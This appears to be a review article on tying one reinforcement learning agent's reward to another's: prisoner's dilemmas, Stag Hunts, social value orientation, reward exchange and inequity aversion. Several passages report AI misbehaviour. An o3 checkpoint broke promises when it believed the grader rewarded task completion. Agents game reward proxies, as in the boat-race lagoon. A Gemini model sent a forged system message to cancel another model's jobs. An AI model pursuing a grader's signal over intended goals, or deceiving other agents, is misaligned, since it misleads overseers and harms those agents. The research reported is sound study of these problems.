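# Can Tying an Agent's Reward to Another's Produce Robust Care in Reinforcement Learning?

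## What it means to tie one agent's reward to another's

Reward coupling trains a reinforcement learning agent on a reward that depends partly on how another agent fares, rising when that partner does well and falling when it does badly. Researchers have used it mainly in simulated games where agents that learn only from their own rewards cause poor outcomes for each other, and in such games it can produce helpful behaviour. But the agent may stop helping when its partner changes or when it finds an easier way to raise the number used to compute its reward, and it may be unable to protect itself from a partner that takes and never gives. Robust care is a disposition to promote the partner's welfare that holds up under all of these conditions.

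### Rewards, policies and games

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a single number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, usually a neural network that assigns each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

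A Markov game models several agents learning in the same world. The next state depends on all the agents' actions, and each agent has its own reward function. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple Markov game called Gathering. Two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play after two hits. Firing earns no points, but agents that each maximised their own return learned to fire often when apples were scarce, because removing the other agent left more apples for them.

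Gathering is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. The standard two-player form has four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to that cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, when 2R exceeds T + S, and when players have at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). In the prisoner's dilemma they have both. Leibo and colleagues applied these conditions to longer games by comparing the long-run payoffs of whole policies. A policy in Gathering, rather than any single move, counts as cooperative if it seldom fires.

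### The formula and what goes into it

The simplest coupling adds a share of the partner's reward to the agent's own:

u = own reward + w × partner's reward

The coupled agent trains on u instead of its own reward. The coupling weight w sets how much a unit of the partner's reward counts relative to a unit of the agent's own. At w = 0 the agent is a selfish learner, which is the usual baseline. At w = 1 it counts both rewards equally, and when w is negative, a drop in the partner's reward raises u.

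Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) use a different notation in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. They multiply the agent's own reward by 1 − α and the partner's by α, which amounts to w = α/(1 − α). They mostly keep α at or below one half, so w is at most 1. This limit makes sense because the agent then accepts a loss only if the partner gains more than the agent gives up. An agent with w = 2 would give up 3 units of reward for its partner to gain 2.

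The formula does not specify what "partner's reward" means. In a simulation, the designer can copy the partner's reward signal, the number that the environment sends to the partner, into the coupled agent's reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes this access and defends it as reasonable among familiar individuals. Outside simulation, the number is rarely available. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that people do not see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and that rival makers of self-driving cars have no reason to share their vehicles' objectives.

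Without access to the partner's reward signal, the agent's reward has to be tied to an estimate of it. In the method of Mohamed and colleagues, the agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then applies that model to what it sees happen to its partner. This estimates the reward the agent itself would have earned in the partner's place, which approximates the partner's reward if both agents earn reward in the same way. An agent that gets its reward from apples would predict high reward for a partner surrounded by apples, even if apples gave the partner no reward.

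Welfare is how well the partner is actually doing. No reward function takes it as a direct input, only a signal or estimate of it, which can be wrong. Philosophers also disagree about what welfare is. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study of how language models treat one another, distinguishes theories that define welfare as good and bad experiences from those that define it as satisfied preferences. For a simple agent in a grid world, researchers in effect treat the reward as the welfare because they have nothing else to go by. With people, the signal can clearly differ from the welfare, since a person can press a button marked "satisfied" after receiving bad advice.

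Reinforcement learning had gaps between reward signals and what designers wanted well before anyone worried about care. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could score highly without finishing the race. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy that the agent optimises. Coupling rewards adds a second such gap, between the partner's reward signal and the partner's welfare.

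### A prisoner's dilemma with coupled rewards

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs make it easy to compute the effect of tying the agents' rewards together. Each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator loses 2.

| Coupled agent | Partner | Own reward | Partner's reward | Coupled reward u |
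|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2w |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | −2 | 4 − 2w |
| cooperates | defects | −2 | 4 | −2 + 4w |
| defects | defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent does better by cooperating when 2 + 2w > 4 − 2w, which means w > 1/2. If the partner defects, the agent does better by cooperating when −2 + 4w > 0, which again means w > 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the agent is indifferent. The threshold is the same in both cases because cooperating always lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, so the agent gives up half a unit for each unit the partner gains. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines the altruism level of a game as the smallest weight at which the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by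 changing only their own. On the plain version of that definition, the altruism level here is 1/2.

Other prisoner's dilemmas have two thresholds. An agent cooperates with a cooperator if w is above (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector if w is above (P − S)/(T − P). Both ratios appear as cutoffs in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4, so an agent with w = 1/2 would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, an odd pattern for anything resembling care. When fear (P − S) outweighs greed (T − R), the order of the thresholds flips, and an agent with w between them cooperates only if it expects cooperation. Hashidate shows that when players cannot see each other's altruism, such a game can have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium with the same payoffs and the same beliefs about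 how altruistic people tend to be, so the amount of cooperation is a poor guide to the size of the weight.

Coupling can also leave an agent open to exploitation, for example by a program that defects in every round. Against this partner in Baker's game, an agent with w = 1 earns a coupled reward of −2 + 4 = 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Training on u therefore teaches it to cooperate, and it loses 2 of its own reward every round while the partner gains 4. Someone who cared only about the total might accept this, because the two rewards add up to 2 per round and mutual defection would yield 0. But if the partner is a selfish learner, unconditional cooperation teaches it to defect, since it earns 4 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. The pair then earns a total of 2 per round, where mutual cooperation would have given 4. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial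 agent in this way in a social dilemma.

### Cooperation without care

An observer who sees only that an agent cooperates cannot tell whether it does so out of concern for its partner, because cooperation benefits the agent itself, or because it pursues a reward that happens to rise when the partner does well.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate for strategic reasons, with no coupling between their rewards. Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against a simple fixed program drawn at random, and had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to adapt to an opponent within a single game. That made them open to extortion, since an opponent could steer them into cooperating on unfair terms.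 When two agents that had learned to extort met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that received the opponent's identity at the start, fell back into mutual defection.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In Baker's game, an agent with w = 0.4 has a real stake in its partner's reward but defects every time.

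Pursuit of a signal is harder to detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies it in language models, where an automated grader scores the model's outputs during training. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intended for as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers trained copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in 87% of trials when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were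 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown with training. A coupled agent poses the same problem, because its helpfulness doesn't show whether it pursues the signal or the other agent's welfare while the two rise and fall together.

Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions benefit or harm others, for those others' sake. They call what their experiments measure "apparent" welfare regard because the same behavior could have other motives. A model that gives up computing time to another model may see sharing as a means to some larger goal. One that adds safeguards to an experiment on other models may have a general aversion to anything that resembles harm.

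### The training reward and the learned goal

Even if an agent's reward were tied to a perfect measure of another's welfare, the agent might not learn to pursue that welfare. During training, reward makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. It does not give the agent a desire for reward or for what the designer intended, and the trained policy can run without reward. What the agent pursues depends on which of the things that accompanied reward its network learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines one possible failure, goal misgeneralisation, as a policy acting on a proxy goal that called for similar behaviour to the intended goal in training but calls for different behaviour in new environments.

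*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this process in mazes. Agents were trained to reach an object of one colour and shape, then offered pairs of objects, many of them new. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, although neither had been rewarded more than the other. When a second stage of training changed the goal object, preferences from the first stage persisted.

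An agent whose reward is tied to a single partner's could likewise learn to care about that partner's welfare, or become attached to a routine or to the partner's colour, and earn the same return in training either way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that training favours any motivation that leads to well-rewarded behaviour, so different motivations can fit equally well. When the reward is flawed, the motivation the developers intended is at a disadvantage.

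### Transfer, manipulation and exploitation

The transfer test is to change the partner or the situation, or to remove the coupling, and see whether the agent still helps. An agent that has learned to open a door for a red partner fails if it walks past a blue one stuck behind the same door. Baker tested removal by training agents with shared rewards and then having them play the original prisoner's dilemma without sharing. The partner's identity also affects language models' behavior. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent regard for models of their own family. Passing the test is not conclusive, because an agent that always chooses "cooperate" would treat every partner alike. The test is more informative when helping requires a different action from the one learned in training.

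In the manipulation test, the agent gets some way to raise the signal, or to stop perceiving it, without helping its partner. Suppose an agent's reward falls as the needle on its partner's hunger gauge rises. The agent passes if it brings food and fails if it bends the needle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent would be a third move that raises the partner's recorded reward without giving the partner anything. Most experimental games have no such move, so behaving well in them is no evidence that an agent would pass the test.

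The exploitation test pairs the agent with a partner that takes advantage of its concern by always defecting or by faking a need. The agent with w = 1 fails this test because it loses 2 to a constant defector every round. An agent can also use deception to take advantage of another. In one setting devised by Cassel and colleagues, two language models needed the same server, and a Gemini model sent a Kimi model a forged system message with a command that would have cancelled the Kimi model's jobs. The models that received such messages generally recognised that the other agent had sent them.

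Designers can give an agent a reason to stop helping an exploiter, for instance through inequity aversion, a penalty for earning less or more than others. But an agent that responds to one exploiter by refusing to help anyone protects itself by giving up the disposition being tested. Baker therefore counted how often an agent defected against a partner that always defects and against one that always cooperates. An agent that defects often against the first and rarely against the second can defend itself and still cooperate with a cooperative partner.

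## Agents that add their partners' rewards to their own

The simplest coupling, adding a share of the partner's reward to the agent's own, works best when the agent has little to lose by helping, as in the Stag Hunt. In this game, two players each choose whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. In the notation of Peysakhovich and Lerer, each gets h if both hunt and m if both forage. If only one hunts, the stag gores the hunter, who gets g, and the forager gets c. The payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g. The game has fear, because a player who hunts alone gets the least, but no greed, because a player whose partner hunts does best by hunting too.

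Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, but foraging together gives each agent less reward. When the penalty for hunting alone is large enough, selfish learners tend to end up foraging. A little doubt about whether the partner will hunt makes foraging look better, and each time one agent forages, the other has more reason to doubt.

### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability p. Peysakhovich and Lerer show that it does better by hunting when p is above

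p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

where α is the weight on the partner's reward. Since c is greater than g, p* falls as α rises, so a prosocial agent needs less confidence in its partner before it hunts. In their simulations h was 2 and both c and m were 1. If g is −2, a selfish agent hunts only when it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. An agent with α = 1/2, which counts both rewards equally, needs only 37.5%. The difference arises because joining a partner that hunts spares it from being gored.

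The partner can stay selfish. As it sees the prosocial agent hunting more often, its estimate of p rises, and once that estimate passes 75%, it hunts for its own benefit. Both agents then earn 2 per round instead of 1, so even a designer who cared only about the prosocial agent's own reward could have a reason to make it prosocial.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which a pair ends up hunting. Once α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), hunting is at least as good as foraging whatever the partner does. If c equals m, this threshold is 1, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward entirely. An agent with α = 1/2 therefore makes the pair more likely to hunt but doesn't guarantee it, as the simulations also showed. In those simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

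None of this requires the agent to care about its partner after training. The pair reaches the better equilibrium because one agent hunts even when its partner might not, and other changes to the learning rule can also produce that behavior. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite earlier methods that made learners optimistic instead of prosocial.

### Larger groups and longer games

In groups of five, the effect of a single prosocial agent depended on how the agents were connected. On a star-shaped network, where four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When every agent played with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. Coupling helped even less in a "weak-link" game, where each agent chose an effort level from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own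 effort. Coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier was high.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural networks on raw pixels in four longer games. Three took place on a 5 × 5 grid:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant was worth 1 point and catching the stag together was worth 5 to each agent. An agent that met the stag alone lost points.
- In Harvest, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents.
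- In Escalation, both agents earned a point for each step they took together along a marked path. If one broke the streak, the other paid a penalty that grew with its length.

The fourth game, Escalation Pong, applied the previous rule to an Atari game. Both players earned a point each time either one hit the ball. When one player missed, the other lost more points the longer the rally had lasted.

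Prosocial agents helped pairs coordinate across the four games, but by different amounts. One prosocial agent made a difference in Harvest, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants. Once one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too. One prosocial agent achieved little in the Markov Stag Hunt, because coupling can reward an agent for helping only after it has happened to help. The stag chased whichever agent was nearest, so early in training that agent usually met it alone, and even a prosocial agent learned to run away.

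Peysakhovich and Lerer list other drawbacks. When an agent has little influence on its partner's reward, adding that reward to its own mostly adds noise, which slows learning. And if the partner cannot adapt, the agent does better by being selfish. For example, if the partner always forages, an agent that keeps hunting would be gored every round.

### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, coupled agents to the way rewards were divided. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation (SVO) from psychology, where it describes how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. At each step the agent's reward angle is

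θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If the agent earns nothing and the others earn something, the angle is 90°. If it earns as much as the others do on average, the angle is 45°, and if only the agent earns anything, it is 0°. The agent's SVO is its target angle, and it trains on

u = own reward − k × |SVO − θ|

where k sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target.

This differs from adding up rewards, because the angle depends only on the ratio between them. An agent that earns 2 while the others average 1 has an angle of about 27°. If its SVO is 45°, it can remove the penalty by raising the others' average to 2 or by cutting its own reward to 1. An agent with an SVO of 90° can hit its target by earning nothing, as long as the others' average is above zero. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty without helping anyone, which is a weakness under the manipulation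 test. The formula also includes the agent's own reward, which discourages pointless sacrifice, but only to the extent that it outweighs the penalty.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in two games, drawing five players at random for each episode. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches and are worth 1 point each. An apple regrows only if others remain nearby, so an agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for good. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning the river means leaving the orchard. Agents could also fire a beam that deducted 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that fired it.

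Some populations were uniform, with every agent given the same SVO, and others were mixed, with SVOs spread around an average. The equality score in the table runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all receive the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
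| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and mixed populations did have higher median returns in both games (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population with that average may have succeeded more because of its high average than because of its variety. At an average of 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing changed the totals only slightly compared with the spread between runs. The researchers also chose k by testing populations of 90° agents, so the poor results at 45° might have been better with a different k.

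The researchers examined individual agents' behavior in one successful mixed population from each game, both with an average SVO of 75°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher SVOs were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch uneaten, and they kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher SVOs removed more pollution and tended to set off for the river while they could still see apples to pick, whereas agents following their short-term interest would have waited for the orchard to run out. On average, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their target SVOs implied.

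These agents helped in ways that suited each game, even as the members of their group changed between episodes. But they never met partners from outside the population they had trained with, so this is a limited form of the transfer test. People seem to respond to the difference that SVO makes. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) found in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* that 45° agents learned to avoid picking up coins at their partner's expense, and that human players rated them as warmer than 0° agents.

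### How much agents need to share

Too little coupling leaves a social dilemma in place, and it is possible to calculate how much a game requires. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) do this with a contract they call reward exchange. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

r′ᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

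The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice, whatever the others do. With two agents, keeping a share s is equivalent to a coupling weight of w = (1 − s)/s.

Baker's prisoner's dilemma gives each agent 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner. If the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 and defecting yields 4s − 2(1 − s) = 6s − 2, so cooperating yields more when s < 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating yields −2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 6s and defecting yields 0, so the condition is the same. The self-interest level is therefore 2/3. An agent that keeps two thirds of its reward and gives away one third counts its partner's reward half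 as much as its own, which matches the earlier threshold of w = 1/2.

Reward exchange also protects a cooperator from a constant defector. A one-sided prosocial agent that cooperates with a defector loses 2 points every round. Under an exchange with s = 2/3, the defector gives up a third of its 4 points and takes on a third of the cooperator's loss, so the cooperator breaks even. This protection comes from a binding agreement, which Willis and colleagues present as a deal between rational, self-interested agents, distinct from altruism. An agent under such a contract has a reason to help its partner for as long as it holds a stake in the partner's reward, much as a shareholder wants a company to prosper.

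For larger groups, let d be what an agent gives up by cooperating and c the total benefit to the others. If the others split that benefit equally, then

s* = c / (c + d(n − 1))

In Baker's game d is 2 and c is 4, so each agent has to weight every other agent's reward at d/c, or 1/2, of its own, however many players there are. The share s* that an agent keeps falls from 2/3 with two players to 1/3 with five and 1/6 with eleven only because it has more partners to share with.

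Sharing with everyone can also mean giving away more reward than necessary. Willis and colleagues consider players arranged in a ring, where each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. If each player shares its reward only with the neighbour who helps it, every player can keep c/(c + d) of its own reward, or 2/3 in this example, however large the ring is.

Long games are too complex for this calculation, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents. They first trained selfish agents, starting with one and adding others until the game was full. Then they lowered s in steps until the group's total reward was statistically indistinguishable from the best they had measured. This was a demanding test because the coupling had to change selfish behavior the agents had already learned. The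 last column gives their results as the weight each agent puts on every other agent's reward.

| Game | Agents | Self-interest level s* | Equivalent weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none | none |

Commons Harvest and Clean Up closely resemble McKee's two games. In Commons Harvest the change was abrupt, with the group averaging 295 points at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. The estimate for Clean Up is less certain. Agents already earned 4,173 points at s = 0.29, compared with 4,613 at s = 0.25, and with five training runs the difference only just met the researchers' lenient significance cutoff of 0.1 (p = 0.06).

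Sharing rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms, a game in which red mushrooms rewarded only the agent that ate them and green ones rewarded everyone. The researchers found that the game was not a social dilemma, although it seemed to set private gain against the common good. Eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow, so a far-sighted selfish agent would eat green ones too. Agents that failed to do so had a learning problem rather than a lack of concern for others.

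When Willis and colleagues trained new agents that had never learned selfish habits in a group, a share somewhat above s* also led them to cooperate, though more slowly. So the amount of coupling a group needs depends partly on what its members have already learned.

### The lazy agent problem

Under complete sharing (s = 1/n), every agent receives the group's average reward, so all of them have exactly the same goal. But each agent is also rewarded for work it did not do. In a group of seven, an apple picked by anyone gives every member 1/7 of a point, including one that stands still.

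In principle, an idle agent still has an incentive to work, because it would receive 1/7 of whatever reward it added. But it has to learn this from a reward that mostly reflects what six other agents are doing. It often receives a high reward after doing nothing, so training can reinforce idleness. Researchers call an agent that stops contributing under a shared reward a lazy agent, and they call the difficulty of working out whose action earned a reward the credit assignment problem.

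Partial sharing makes an agent's own contribution easier to detect. At s = 0.29, an agent gets about 2.5 times as much reward from an apple it picks as from one another agent picks. In the 2025 experiments, newly trained groups did best at the self-interest level, ahead of those with a fully shared reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that the stronger individual incentive made credit assignment easier and may have prevented laziness, although they did not test this explanation separately.

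An agent can sometimes help its partners by doing nothing. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a fully shared reward together collected less than a single trained agent did alone, which Willis and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of coordinating agents that learn independently. All seven would have been better off if six had waited in an empty corner. A measure of care based on activity would have given those six low scores for helping the group.

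McKee and colleagues found a different version of the problem in their uniform populations of 90° agents. Each agent's target was for the others to earn rewards and for itself to earn none, but some agents had to pick the apples. Most agents gave up their own rewards to support the group while a few specialised in collecting, so total rewards were high but equality scores were low, at 0.29 and 0.41. The agents also kept these roles when the group's membership changed radically. An agent that keeps serving whoever is present would do well on a simple transfer test, but it has no defence against partners that take everything, and it may be acting more from habit than from attention to what those partners need.

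### When each agent counts the other's coupled reward

The methods above all feed the agent the rewards that others receive from the game. A designer could instead use the partner's coupled reward, reasoning that a partner who cares about others is better off when they do well. If both agents are built this way, each one's reward depends on the other's:

u₁ = r₁ + a × u₂
u₂ = r₂ + b × u₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the game, and a and b are the coupling weights. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

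u₁ = (r₁ + a × r₂) / (1 − ab)

The denominator comes from feedback between u₁ and u₂. One extra point for agent 1 raises u₂ by b, which raises u₁ by a further ab, then by (ab)², and so on. With both weights at 0.5, this feedback multiplies the reward by 1.33. The factor is 5.3 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as ab approaches 1.

Economists met this problem in models of altruism. Theodore Bergstrom's 1989 paper *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* posed it as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who each get happiness from eating spaghetti and from the other's happiness. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, draw on Bergstrom and on earlier work by David Pearce to show what happens when both weights are 2. The equations still have a solution, u₁ = −(r₁ + 2r₂)/3, but its sign is reversed, so two agents that are supposed to love each other would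 both score higher when either one lost reward. Pearce called such a system unstable because a loss of 1 to one person lowers the other's utility by 2, which lowers the first's by another 4, and the losses keep growing.

Below the limit, the loop between two agents is mostly harmless. Dividing by 1 − ab increases every reward by the same factor, so the partner's reward still counts a times as much as the agent's own, and the agent's best action is the same as if it had been coupled to r₂ directly. But the loop changes what u₂ means. When agent 1 earns a point for itself, u₂ rises by at least b, even though its partner has received nothing from the game.

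In larger groups, the loop also changes how much weight agents give each other's rewards. If n agents all put weight w on each other's coupled rewards, solving the equations gives an effective weight on the others' game rewards of w/(1 − (n − 2)w). For seven agents, a nominal weight of 0.13 has an effective weight of about 0.37, and the system breaks down at a nominal weight of 1/6. The weight of 0.4 that was enough in Commons Harvest would be far past that point if applied to coupled rewards. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when such systems give each person a single well-defined set of preferences. In the linear case, it is enough that each agent's weights on all the others add up to less than 1.

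Researchers disagree about which of the partner's rewards an agent should count. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, prefer the partner's full, coupled value because it includes everything that matters to the partner, including its concern for others. They report that David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued for using only private values, which avoids infinite regress and the risk of counting the same benefit twice. Under reasonable conditions, a model that uses full values can be rewritten as one that uses private values, so the choice doesn't affect what can be expressed.

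Agents that care about each other can still all end up worse off if they count each other's benefits but not each other's costs. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are considering a larger flat that costs an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for a room of their own and another $50 for the other to have one. The benefits seem to total $300, so they should take the flat. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100, and each is also sorry about the other's loss. The $300 total leaves out this regret, though it includes their pleasure at each other's rooms. A coupled agent whose reward signal included its partner's gains but not its partner's costs would make the same error, and could keep trying to help in ways that left its partner worse off.

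## Agents that are penalised for inequality

An agent with an inequity aversion penalty loses reward whenever it earns more or less than others. The penalty gives an agent that is ahead a reason to share, and an agent that is behind a reason to stop helping whoever is exploiting it. But the penalty depends only on the gap between rewards, so an agent that is behind can also reduce it by harming whoever is ahead.

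### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

The standard formula comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* by Fehr and Schmidt, a 1999 economics paper. If n players receive payoffs x₁ to xₙ, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over all the other players j. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others, nicknamed envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, nicknamed guilt. Neither nickname implies that an artificial agent feels anything.

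Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a player who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to that player. With β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

With two players, the formula works like a coupling weight whose sign depends on who is ahead. A player who is ahead puts a positive weight, β/(1 − β), on the other's payoff. For a player who is behind, the weight is −α/(1 + α), so that player gains when the other loses.

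This change of sign can protect an agent from exploitation. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4 and the cooperator −2, a gap of 6. The defector's utility is then 4 − 6β, while mutual cooperation gives 2, so the agent does better by cooperating if β is above 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives −2 − 6α and defecting gives 0, so the agent defects whatever its weights are. An agent with β above 1/3 therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which no fixed coupling weight achieves in this game.

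The penalty has turned the game into a kind of Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best only if the partner is likely to cooperate too. The more envious an agent is, the more confident it must be that its partner will cooperate. With β = 0.5, an agent with α = 0.5 must be at least 83% sure. An agent with α = 5 must be 97% sure, because cooperating alone would give it a utility of −32. Fehr and Schmidt similarly found that when players contribute to a shared fund and cannot punish each other, cooperation is harder to sustain the more contributors dislike falling behind free riders.

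### Comparing rewards over time

The original formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a Markov game earn rewards at different moments. An agent that eats an apple now is not necessarily richer than one that ate an apple two steps ago. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore gave each agent a running total that fades over time:

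eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. At every step, the agent trains on

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Each agent could see everyone's running total.

Because the penalty applies at every step, small weights can have large effects. Suppose γλ is 0.95 and an agent eats one apple while nobody else eats any. Its total is ahead of the others' by 1, then 0.95, then about 0.90, and so on. These gaps add up to 20, so a guilt weight of only 0.05 eventually subtracts 1 point from the agent's reward, the full value of the apple.

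### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, a game that closely resembles HarvestPatch. As in McKee's games, an apple is worth 1 point, and when one agent hits another with the beam, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. An agent that shoots and misses loses no points.

In Cleanup, the river starts with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so no agent earns a reward until some agents clean the river with a second beam.

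In Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none.

Selfish learners did poorly in both games. Guilt helped most in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to clean large amounts of waste consistently. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent with more apples than the others could quickly learn that cleaning reduced its penalty, because cleaning gave the others more to eat. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because envious agents could fine free riders but the fines did not make cleaning more attractive.

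In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Even a single envious agent helped a great deal, by fining others that took too many apples until they learned to harvest more slowly. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it.

In both games, selfish behavior takes a long time to reduce an agent's own harvest, so the agent has difficulty learning the connection. Inequality appears much sooner. Delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup eliminated its benefit, and the envy penalty in Harvest worked only if it coincided with the overharvesting. So the penalties helped partly by giving the agent an early warning of harm that would later reach it, and a selfish agent with enough foresight would have some use for the same warning.

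A simpler experiment gives better evidence of concern for others. Two agents were in separate rooms, and only one had apples. That agent could press a button to send all its uneaten apples to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although doing so could only reduce their own harvest.

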